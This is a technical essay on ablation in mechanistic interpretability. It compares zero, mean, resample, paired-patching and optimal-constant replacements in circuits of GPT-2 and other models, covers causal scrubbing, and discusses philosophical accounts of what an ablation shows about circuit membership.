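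Resampling two components that always agree produced the mismatched pair (4, 6), which is an example of spoofing by contradiction. In the classifier, the misleading activation is an ordinary one that contradicts nothing, so keeping a network on-distribution doesn't prevent spoofing.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done a task without a given component. They measure performance by the expected loss relative to the full model's own predictions, and they change only the component's activation. The new value must be independent of the input, or the component could still pass on information about it. Of the replacements that meet this condition, they count only the one with the lowest expected loss. If two replacements both remove everything the component conveyed about the input, and one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from removing that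 information.

For a constant $c$, let the expected loss on the task be

$$g(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,L\big(M(x \mid do(a = c)),\ M(x)\big)\right]$$

The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value of $c$ that minimises $g$. With KL divergence, the full model's loss is zero, so $g(a^*)$ equals the loss gap between the ablated and full models.

No other input-independent replacement has a smaller gap. To prove this, let $\tilde{a}$ be any replacement, possibly random, that is independent of $x$. Once we fix $\tilde{a} = c$, the inputs still follow their usual distribution, so the expected loss is $g(c)$. Averaging over the possible values of $\tilde{a}$ gives

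$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{a}}\left[\,L\big(M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})),\ M(x)\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a}}\,[\,g(\tilde{a})\,] \ \ge\ g(a^*)$$

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all special cases. Paired patching isn't, since its replacement depends on $x$.

The three constructed components from earlier illustrate this result. Component A outputs 4 or 6 and feeds $\max(0, a-3)$. Its best constant is 5, which gives a squared error of 1, the same as mean ablation. Component B always outputs 5, so its best constant is 5 and its error is 0. Component C outputs −2 or +2 and feeds an absolute-value function. Using either value as the constant gives an error of 0, whereas the mean gave an error of 4.

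No formula gives $a^*$ in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For an attention head, they train the 64 numbers that the head produces before the output matrix, so the constant can only write to parts of the residual stream that the head can reach.

### Results for components and circuits

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. For the median component, the third column gives the optimal gap as a percentage of the gap for that row's method.

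| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share | Rank correlation with paired patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the first three shares can't exceed 100%, so only how far they fall below 100% is informative. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. If they are right, spoofing accounts for 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resampling for the median component.

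"Spoofing" is a loose label for all of this excess error. For example, the entire error of 4 from zeroing component B counts as spoofing, although it comes from removing a constant that the next function depends on. The excess is better described as damage that a different constant would have avoided.

To find circuits, Li and Janson trained the constants together with a mask that selects which edges to keep. The mask can partly ablate an edge during the search, so gradients indicate which edges to restore. On IOI, with 1,000 edges kept, the loss was 32% lower than with paired patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

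Li and Janson also compared the circuits that researchers had found by hand with the best circuits from their own search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of the manual IOI circuit, and 42% below that of the manual circuit for completing years. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% and 70–84% below those of the manual circuits. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as a sign that spoofing had made the manual circuits look worse than they are. That is plausible, but optimal ablation also trains a separate vector for every component with an ablated edge, and together these vectors may help a circuit in ways that never occur in the full model.

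A third experiment studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with the embeddings of the subject's tokens altered. The researcher then restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" they recover. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing them with trained constants, which keep nothing of the original embeddings, lowered it to 8.7%.

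With constants, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, restoring any five layers recovered at most 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15–23, the average was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson trained the constants to make the restored run as accurate as possible, which might have inflated the scores. But constants scored lower than noise in these middle layers, which suggests that inflation isn't the whole explanation.

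### Later tests of optimal ablation

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different replacement values. Its score is the average distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with paired patching. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5, the scores were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07, respectively.

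*MIB* is a weak test of optimal ablation. It evaluated every circuit with paired patching, which favours circuits found the same way. To save computation, it also learned the constants in advance instead of together with the circuit. Li and Janson had warned that edge attribution patching doesn't suit optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing. In the one model with a known circuit, optimal constants scored 0.77, means 0.78 and paired patching 0.73, with higher scores being better. The computation optimal ablation needs is a more lasting problem, since *MIB* reports that the method becomes intractable as models grow.

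Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The table gives their results for four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with faithfulness based on the average logit difference. Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP-IG are automated search methods.

| Circuit | Faithfulness: mean | Paired | Optimal | Errors reproduced: mean | Paired | Optimal |
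|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

Optimal ablation brought the Edge Pruning circuit's score much closer to 1 than mean ablation did, but moved the manual circuit's score further away. Its constants are chosen to minimise KL divergence, so they need not produce the best logit difference. With these constants, all four circuits agreed with the model on at least 99% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on fewer than half of those it got wrong. The loss can be low despite this disagreement because GPT-2 small rarely makes a mistake on IOI.

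Mean ablation also misses most of the errors, so the trained constants aren't the main reason they are missing. When Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads that the manual circuit omits, the share of errors reproduced under mean ablation rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. The higher share under paired patching doesn't show that paired patching is a better test, because a circuit that chose between the two names at random would reproduce half the errors.

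### Objections to the least damaging value

The definition allows $a^*$ to be off-distribution. In the network with a hidden pathway, $Y = \max(0, a-3) + \max(0, 2-a)$, the component outputs 4 or 6 and $Y$ is 1 or 3. The best constant is any value that makes $Y$ equal 2. Both 5 and 0 do this, but 0 does it by activating the second unit, $\max(0, 2-a)$, which outputs zero on every ordinary input.

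An off-distribution value can even be strictly better. Suppose a later unit reads $a$ whenever $a$ is at least 2, and otherwise reads a backup component that carries the same number. Setting $a$ to 0 then reproduces the output perfectly, so the optimal gap is zero even though the network uses $a$ on every ordinary input. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate unused mechanisms, but argue that a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task because the redundancy would waste capacity. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a reason for caution, although they are already partly active in the intact model.

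Li and Janson also reject the requirement that the network stay on-distribution. The value of one neuron is usually almost determined by the others in its layer, so nearly any change to it creates a combination that no input produces. They think what matters is whether the replacement acts as misleading information in later computation. This is a good argument against banning all unnatural states, but it doesn't help a researcher recognise a constant that works by activating a backup mechanism.

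The best constant also depends on the task and the loss. If component A outputs 4 on 90% of inputs instead of half, its best constant moves from 5 to 4.2 under squared error, and is 4 under absolute error. A component's importance therefore depends on the prompt distribution and the error measure, and a constant trained on IOI may be a poor choice for another task.

Li and Janson chose a loss that compares the ablated model with the full model's probabilities, rather than with a single correct token, because it gives more information per prompt and prevents the ablated model from scoring better than the original. An ablated model can score better when researchers measure only the correct token and a circuit leaves out components that make that token less likely.

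*Through the Looking Glass* shows, for zero ablation, why less damage isn't automatically better evidence. When everything outside the circuit was replaced, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled activations. Zeroing those components removes signals that oppose the prediction, so the higher score is less informative. Optimal ablation with KL divergence is less exposed to this problem because it penalises too much confidence as well as too little.

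Woodward's conditions don't require the least damaging value either. A trained constant is the same on every prompt, so it meets the conditions exactly as well as zero or a single mean does. His definition of a cause requires only that some intervention change the outcome, whereas Li and Janson look for the constant that changes it least. A large optimal gap is strong evidence that the component's variation matters for the task, because no constant could replace it. A gap of zero shows only that one constant is good enough; components B and C both have a gap of zero, but setting either to another value can change the output.

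Even the optimal constant can cause spoofing. If the next unit treats all positive values as one input and all other values as another, no constant can represent uncertainty between the two. Training the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, could teach later components to treat zero as missing information, but Li and Janson point out that this means studying a different model. Dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

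### Resampling within a hypothesis

In *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the researcher states which differences between inputs shouldn't matter to each component, then swaps activations in every way the statement permits. The researcher doesn't look for a harmless value.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and must determine whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that one component checks the first number, another checks the second, a third combines the results, and everything else is irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number exceeds 3 both times, so the hypothesis implies that the first component's activations on these inputs are interchangeable.

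The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each component that is important under the hypothesis, it draws a new input that agrees with the current one on the feature the component supposedly represents, and then does the same for the components feeding into it. For components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, it draws any input. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change.

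Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% means the loss matches the original, and 0% means it matches the loss after shuffling the labels. Two partial accounts of the model scored 88% and 84%, but an account that combined them scored 72%. More specific accounts allow more activations to be swapped, and the combined one mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, scored 35%. Adding further pathways raised the score to 86%.

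Redwood Research prefer resampling to zeros and means because they want to test whether a component's activations carry relevant information, not whether the model could do without the component. Li and Janson disagree with them on this. For example, suppose a later unit reads the two components $a$ and $b$, which are always both 4 or both 6, and outputs $\max(0, |a-b|-1)$, which is 0 on every ordinary input. Setting $a$ to 5 leaves the output at 0, so the optimal gap is zero. Resampling $a$ creates a mismatch half the time, which raises the output to 1 and gives a mean squared error of 0.5. The best constant therefore shows that the task doesn't need the information in $a$, while resampling shows that the network's output would change if $a$ contradicted $b$.

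Causal scrubbing is limited by the quality of the data and the hypothesis. The dataset may have no other input with the required feature. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. The test can also pass an incomplete hypothesis. An account of IOI that ignores the negative name mover heads may score well because those heads work against the right answer, and scrambling them removes that effect.

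The method has had limited influence. In a later comment on the post, a co-author said its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, and suggested that few people built on the method because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with reasonable success on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

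### Paired prompts and the midpoint between them

Li and Janson think paired patching is popular mainly because it reduces contradictions between components. However, the replacement keeps whatever information the two prompts share, and some of that may help with the task. Someone also has to design a suitable alteration for each task, and one may not exist for general behaviours.

Leaked information should reduce the damage, but paired patching still gave higher losses than optimal ablation in the IOI circuits. Li and Janson infer that paired patching must also spoof. The corrupted sports prompts are a clear case, because they always favoured a wrong answer.

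Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe this on a single scale. Take a prompt $x$ and a partner $\hat{x}$ that calls for the opposite answer, and let $\bar{a}$ be the midpoint of the component's two activations. For a replacement value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v - \bar{a}}{a(x) - \bar{a}}$$

The original activation has a dose of 1, the partner prompt's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. Replacing the original activation with the partner's removes the signal for one answer and adds an equally strong signal for the other. Using the midpoint instead only removes the original signal, because the midpoint is the same for both prompts and so contains no information about which one is running.

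Zero can fall almost anywhere on this scale. If the activation is 6 on one prompt and 4 on its partner, the midpoint is 5. Zero then has a dose of −5 on the first prompt, which is five times the opposite signal, and +5 on the second, which amplifies the original signal. The same replacement value therefore pushes the model away from its original answer on the first prompt and toward it on the second.

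Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four language models that judged statements true or false. They intervened on one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the answer. The contribution changed reliably with the dose for 68 of them. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models. The response levelled off beyond −1. Where the answer responds linearly, a full swap changes it twice as much as the midpoint does, so half of the swap's effect comes from the inserted signal.

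The midpoint also has drawbacks. It needs paired prompts, it preserves everything the two prompts share, and, like a mean, it may be a value that the component never takes.

### Partial ablations that stop errors cancelling

Even harmless-looking replacements can mislead when a researcher ablates many components together. Niels and Iván describe a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. One does the task, one always outputs +1 and one always outputs −1. Zeroing both constant nodes changes nothing, but zeroing either alone makes the answer wrong. A search over which components to ablate can make a small circuit look faithful by selecting ablations whose effects cancel.

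Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, guard against this by ablating parts of the network in many combinations and to varying degrees. They split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, and train a second network to give each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. The test then multiplies the piece by a factor

$$r \in [\,g,\ 1\,]$$

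A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while the researcher can multiply a piece with an importance of 0 by any factor from 0 (deleting it) to 1 (keeping it). The output should hardly change whichever factors the researcher chooses.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, draws the factors at random. In the example with +1 and −1, two independent factors leave an error of $r_1 - r_2$, whose mean square is $\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. Complete ablation misses this error because the two nodes cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary that uses gradients to search for the most damaging factors. In this example, it would keep one node and delete the other, which gives an error of 1.

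The language model tested had 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 on new text. The loss was 2.84 with random factors and 2.94 with every piece of zero importance deleted. Against the adversary, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.26 after 160. The decomposition therefore withstands random ablation quite well but fails against a determined adversary.

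Partial ablation is meant to test whether a supposedly irrelevant part stays irrelevant when ablated by any amount and in any combination with other parts. It requires many extra runs, and a part scaled by ½ still passes on information about the input. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable, which leaves open how strong an adversary should be.

### Projection onto natural activations

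Another possible remedy is to ablate a component and then move the resulting activations to the nearest state the network naturally produces. A second network could learn the set of natural states, or manifold, from recorded activations. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty to DAS that similarly pulls altered activations towards averages of natural ones, and a version of Liu and Chen's detector moves later activations towards nearby natural combinations.

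The rest of the network may still contain the information the researcher wanted to remove. Suppose again that two components always agree, so the only natural states are (4, 4) and (6, 6). Replacing the first component with its mean gives (5, 4) or (5, 6). The nearest natural states are (4, 4) and (6, 6) respectively, so projection undoes the ablation on every input.

Zeroing the first component gives (0, 4) or (0, 6), and the nearest natural state to both is (4, 4). Projecting to that state restores the original on half of the inputs. On the other half, it changes both components, including the one the researcher meant to leave alone, and makes the network treat the input as a different one. Every activation is on-distribution, so the effect is purely spoofing.

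Researchers who measure the importance of input features face a related problem. According to Li and Janson, they often replace a feature with a sample from its distribution given all the other features, sometimes using a generative model. This works for a pixel because its neighbours only partly determine it. Inside a network, the other components almost determine a component's activation, so the sample is close to the original value and the replacement removes hardly any information. Conditioning on fewer components would remove more, but the sampled value could then contradict the components left out. Resample ablation is the case where the sample is conditioned on no other components.

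## What an ablation result allows one to say about circuit membership

A researcher overwrites an attention head, the logit difference falls, and the head goes into the circuit. A sceptic could object to this inference as follows:

1. A component belongs to a circuit only if an ideal intervention on it would change the behaviour.
2. Ablations are not ideal interventions.
3. Ablations that depart from the ideal in different ways give different verdicts on the same component.
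4. Therefore an ablation does not establish that a component belongs to a circuit.

The conclusion is too strong, because an imperfect test can still be good evidence. The claim that ablations are never ideal interventions is also false, because zeros, a single mean and independently resampled activations all meet Woodward's conditions if X is the component's full activation vector. But the sceptic can repair the argument by pointing out that an ablation may push an activation outside the range in which the relation under study holds, and that its effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Either is enough to make verdicts about circuit membership differ.

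### Easy to establish, hard to rule out

One damaging ablation is enough to make a component a cause in Woodward's sense, which is too generous a standard for circuit membership.

Showing that a component is not a cause is much harder, because an untested value or a different background might have revealed an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulability gives an example from genetics in which inactivating one gene complex leaves a trait unchanged because a second complex, normally inactive, takes over. The geneticist finds the first complex's role by holding the second inactive and then varying the first. The backup heads in the IOI circuit make the same combined experiment necessary, and no replacement value for a single head can substitute for it.

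*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains language models further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour. Cutting every edge of the condensed IOI circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut individually (all figures are medians over eight models and three random seeds). The behaviour depends on something in that set of edges, but testing them one at a time would have missed most of them.

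In Craver's account, membership also requires that the component's activation change with the phenomenon, and a circuit can pass an ablation test without meeting that requirement. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the work on weight-sparse transformers, compared the same nodes in a pruned circuit and in the full model. In the pruned circuit for choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, one node was active in one direction when the first name was female, and it suppressed "him". In the full model, the node's activation at the last token did not depend on the first name, so the node could not have been suppressing "him" in response to a female first name.

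A simpler pronoun task gave a similar result. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over all the tokens in the pruned circuit. It still worked because the numbers it copied were close to zero at every token except the name. The researcher could discover both discrepancies by recording activations in the intact model, which requires no replacement value.

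Baumgartner and Casini argue that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole to test its parts. If they are right, a sceptic who insists on ideal interventions on both the whole and its parts would have to reject lesion experiments in neuroscience as well as ablations, which is a good reason to set a weaker requirement.

### Using a test whose error is known

A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy is still useful to someone who knows about the error. If they knew only that it never reads too light, they could still treat the reading as an upper limit on the weight.

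Some ablation errors have a known direction. If replacing a component with even the optimal constant greatly harms performance, the component's variation matters for the task. If Gao and colleagues are right that unnatural activations usually harm performance, a circuit's success with the rest of the model ablated is better evidence than a failure would be, unless a search selected the circuit for succeeding under that same ablation.

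For other errors, a control gives an estimate of the size. Suppose the measured drop in performance is

$$D = T + e$$

where $T$ is the drop due to losing what the component contributes to the task and $e$ is the error introduced by the test. If the researcher knows that $e$ is at most $e_{\max}$, then any $D$ above $e_{\max}$ shows that $T$ is positive. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and type for roughly this reason. A random set gives an estimate of $e$, not a guaranteed maximum, and it can't correct for damage that is peculiar to the components in the circuit.

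If the direction of $e$ is unknown, a result close to zero is hard to interpret. Layer normalisation can hide a real loss by amplifying what remains after an ablation, and a backup head or a normally inactive pathway can also hide one. An ablation with no effect is therefore usually weaker evidence against membership than a large, well-controlled drop is for it.

### Does the ablation define the task?

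Miller and colleagues hold that different verdicts on circuit membership need not conflict, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. The clearest example is the position edge in their compiled transformer. On this view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include whatever decides that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted and want to know how the model chooses between the names.

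The word "mean" isn't specific enough for this purpose, because the reference distribution determines which information stays constant. A reader of the team's blog post pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would remove the expectation of a name about as well as zeros do, and Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise.

This reply explains some disagreements well, but not all. Means and resampled activations taken from the same prompts preserve the same constant information and remove the same information about the input, so they should set the same task. Yet when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes, the IOI circuit scored significantly lower with resampling than with means. The task hadn't changed, so some other effect of the replacement must account for the difference. Choosing the task after seeing the scores is also risky, because any failed test could then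 count as a success at some other task.

Another commenter took a stronger position, which is that a question has one correct ablation once somebody has stated it clearly enough. To find out how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, for example, one should use zeros. The commenter regarded mean and resample ablation as cheap approximations to a single quantity, the circuit's average output over the states its complement might be in. If $f(x, y)$ is the output when the circuit processes $x$ and the complement is in state $y$, the three quantities are

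$$\text{mean: } f(x,\, \mathbb{E}[y]) \qquad \text{one resampled run: } f(x,\, y') \qquad \text{target: } \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[f(x, y)]$$

Averaging many resampled runs approaches the target, but mean ablation may not. If a component outputs −2 and +2 equally often and feeds an absolute-value function, the target is 2, but mean ablation gives 0. Miller and colleagues kept mean ablation because a single resampled run pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. Averaging the outputs over many independent draws largely fixes this.

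A sufficiently clear question has one right ablation, but the question has to specify details that few researchers would think to include, such as whether to average the resampled runs before or after computing the error. For the component that outputs 4 or 6 and feeds $\max(0, a-3)$, the mean squared error is 1 if the researcher averages the outputs of the resampled runs and then compares the average with the original output, but 2 if the researcher squares the error of each run and then averages. With a cut-off of 1.5, the component is in the circuit only under the second method.

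Zero ablation is also a doubtful way to answer the question about reproducing a behaviour from scratch. Rewriting a network can change the effect of zeroing a component even if all the network's predictions stay the same, but a question about behaviour should have the same answer for both versions.

### Allowing only ordinary values

Other researchers would settle the matter by allowing only replacement values that the component takes on real inputs, as causal scrubbing does. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a neuron supposedly exceeds some threshold exactly when a token is a variable containing a string. If so, swapping one ordinary value above the threshold for another should make no difference. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any it had during pretraining should also make no difference.

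The best argument for this rule is that an explanation of how a model normally works should hold for every normal value, and nobody could blame a failure on an abnormal one.

However, a value that is ordinary for the model can be very unusual for the task. Suppose a node is silent whenever the model closes a string, but elsewhere in the code carries a strong signal to close a bracket. Inserting that signal into a string prompt would probably spoil the answer. The test would then count the node as relevant to closing strings, although it does nothing on those prompts. Using only values from string prompts would avoid this, but the test couldn't then detect anything that stays constant across them. So the researcher still has to choose a reference distribution when following the rule.

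### This value rather than that one

Stating what each ablation compares is a better way to reconcile the verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes a contrastive view of causes, on which a complete causal claim has four parts: $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Her moderate smoking is a cause of the cancer compared with not smoking, but helps prevent the cancer compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock argues that there is no further fact about whether moderate smoking causes cancer apart from such comparisons.

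In an ablation, $c$ is the original activation and $c^*$ is the replacement value. The performance measure determines the contrast in the effect. The logit difference, for instance, measures the model's preference for "Mary" rather than "John", but does not measure its preference for "Mary" rather than "the". A component that always outputs 5 makes a difference to the next function by outputting 5 rather than 0. Resampling replaces 5 with 5, so it makes no comparison. The two ablation results do not contradict each other, because only zero ablation tests the effect of outputting 5 rather than 0.

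The contrastive view is easier to defend for activations than for everyday causes. Defenders of ordinary two-part causal claims reply that one can check whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and by that test Jane's smoking did cause her cancer. The test works there because "without smoking" has a natural meaning. A network component has no equally natural way of being absent, since an activation of zero has no special standing.

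Some philosophers treat causation as relative to a default state, meaning whatever counts as normal in the situation. Craver and colleagues similarly require the states an intervention imposes on a part to overlap with those the part normally takes. For a neural network, that requirement would favour contrasts between the values a component takes on different prompts. But a researcher who wants to know what keeps the output steady has good reason to study other contrasts.

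Stating the contrast dissolves the disagreement over the position edge in the compiled transformer, and many of the conflicts between zero ablation and the other methods. Several kinds of disagreement survive it:

- **Different backgrounds.** Swapping the same two activations of name mover head 9.9 matters far more when the rest of the network is processing the corrupted prompt than when it is processing the clean one.
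- **Different cut-offs.** Li and Subramani count a component as part of a task's circuit if it appears in the circuits for at least half of the individual prompts. With one search method, such components make up a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit. If a component has to appear for every prompt, the average share falls to 38.5%.
- **Mistakes.** Code that overwrites the wrong 64 numbers gives a wrong answer about the head, however carefully the researcher describes the contrast. A poor gradient estimate of a patching effect can also be wrong.
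- **Several circuits that pass the same test.** Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, show that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by the usual formal definitions and yet contain a smaller circuit that is too.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found more of this last problem in a toy network with only four ideal inputs. Several subcircuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Also patching the rest of the network narrowed these to one set of nodes, but different sets of edges between those nodes still scored the same, so the ablation results did not determine which edges belonged to the circuit.

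A true contrast can also mislead about the mechanism. In the constructed network whose second unit is inactive on every ordinary input, the output is 1 rather than 2 because $a$ is 4 rather than 0. But the 2 comes entirely from that unit, so the comparison doesn't show how the network usually produces its answer.

### Ablation as a model with three variables

The theory of causal abstraction gives a more formal account of how little an ablation test claims. It asks when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, represent an ablation experiment with just three variables: an input $x$, an output $Y$, and a switch $z$ that is 1 if the researcher has performed the ablation and 0 otherwise. If $M(x)$ is the intact network's output and $D(x)$ is the damaged behaviour that the researcher predicts, then

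$$Y(x, z) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } z = 0 \\ D(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \end{cases}$$

The simple model is correct if the ablated network produces $D(x)$. For a test of faithfulness, $z = 1$ means that the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit, and the behaviour that should survive replaces $D(x)$.

A hypothesis about a circuit can predict exactly how the model will behave after ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model reads examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and then continues the pattern. If certain heads add the extra one, ablating them should make the model give ordinary sums, and it did so on 100% of the prompts. This is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy alone, since general damage would be unlikely to leave the model so good at addition.

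The three-variable model does not represent what the heads compute. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept, not how the network uses it. Two different accounts of how the heads add one would predict the same result in this experiment.

The switch also does not record the replacement value, which a complete description of the ablation needs. It is off when the component has the value the prompt gives it and on otherwise, so zero and the mean both turn it on. But for the component that outputs 4 or 6 and feeds $\max(0, a-3)$, zeroing makes the output 0 and mean ablation makes it 2, so no single $D(x)$ can be correct for both. A researcher must therefore either link the switch to one chosen ablation or replace it with a variable that has more than two values.

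Real networks seldom match such predictions exactly. According to Geiger and colleagues, assessing an approximate match requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two outputs, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the results. Two researchers who use the same replacement value could still report different faithfulness scores if they differ on one of these choices.

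### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to follow a practice common in econometrics. A paper should state whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", meaning that a high faithfulness score measures what happened under the intervention, but the researcher still has to explain why it singles out the proposed mechanism.

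To show that the practice is missing, Lin and Liu first had one person check ten papers, including the main texts. None had a dedicated section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and general method. Readers can't normally tell from an abstract whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the second audit provides very little evidence about the papers themselves. The smaller audit is more informative, although Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and do not offer it as an estimate for the whole field.

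The 30-paper audit also counted papers that treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions. The count was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders. They say their case rests on what causal claims logically require, not on these numbers, and that seems right.

Their list of assumptions could be better suited to ablation, though. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit accounts for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant ones, and the performance measure captures the property of interest. The first matters if a paper claims to have found the whole circuit, but one head can belong to a circuit even if the researcher has missed others. None of the three concerns the replacement value or the reference distribution, so an author could state them all and still leave the reader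 unable to tell what the ablation compared.

*Circuit Condensation* makes a more careful claim. Its circuits pass a test in which every edge outside them carries activations from a corrupted prompt. When those edges carried mean activations instead, the docstring circuits scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, though one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper reports these failures and notes that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

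A claim about a single head can be just as narrow. For example, replacing head 9.9's activation with the one from a paired prompt containing three different names lowers the logit difference by 0.294 on average, over 1,000 pairs, when the rest of GPT-2 small processes the IOI prompt as usual. Calling head 9.9 a name mover requires further evidence about what the head attends to and writes.

Lin and Liu expect some authors to respond to such a requirement with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a paper tests. Others may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the methods of causal science. Lin and Liu answer that those authors can describe their results without causal language. But saying which components are responsible for a behaviour is already a causal claim.

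### When several methods agree

If it is unclear which replacement value to use, one can try several. Agreement between the results is weaker evidence if the different ablations are likely to be wrong about the same components.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three methods picks out 90% of the components that belong to a circuit and also 20% of those that don't. One positive verdict then multiplies the odds of membership by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. If the methods err independently, three positive verdicts multiply the odds by $4.5^3$, or about 91. Now let a fraction $s$ of the non-members have some feature that fools all the methods. Then

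$$\frac{P(\text{all methods say member} \mid \text{member})}{P(\text{all methods say member} \mid \text{non-member})} \ \le\ \frac{1}{s}$$

because the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't be less than $s$. If $s$ is 10%, which is half of the false positives in this example, no number of agreeing methods can multiply the odds by more than 10. Three methods multiply them by about 7, provided their other errors are independent.

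Ablation methods share some errors. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warned that a search can exploit ablations whose effects cancel, whether it uses zeros or means, so repeating it with the other value would not remove the problem.

Different ablations can also share errors that come from their reference data. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that its method for ranking backup heads gives stable results with zeros, means, resampled activations and Gaussian noise. For a simpler ranking based on ablating one head at a time, the scores were 0.603, 0.753, 0.691 and 0.699 respectively. The last three replacements came from the same 96 IOI prompts, pooled over every token position, so they have the same expected value and none of them preserves information about position. Their agreement is some evidence that the spread of the replacement values doesn't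 matter much, but it can't show that pooling the positions was harmless. Zero ablation is a more independent check, though it doesn't preserve position information either.

The experiment on addition is more convincing. Zero ablation, mean ablation over ordinary addition problems, and replacements chosen separately for each prompt all stopped the model from adding the extra one, so it gave the ordinary sum every time. These methods may share errors too, but to produce this result, a shared error would have to remove exactly the extra one and leave the rest of the addition intact. The precision of the result supports *Function Induction and Task Generalization* more than the number of methods does.

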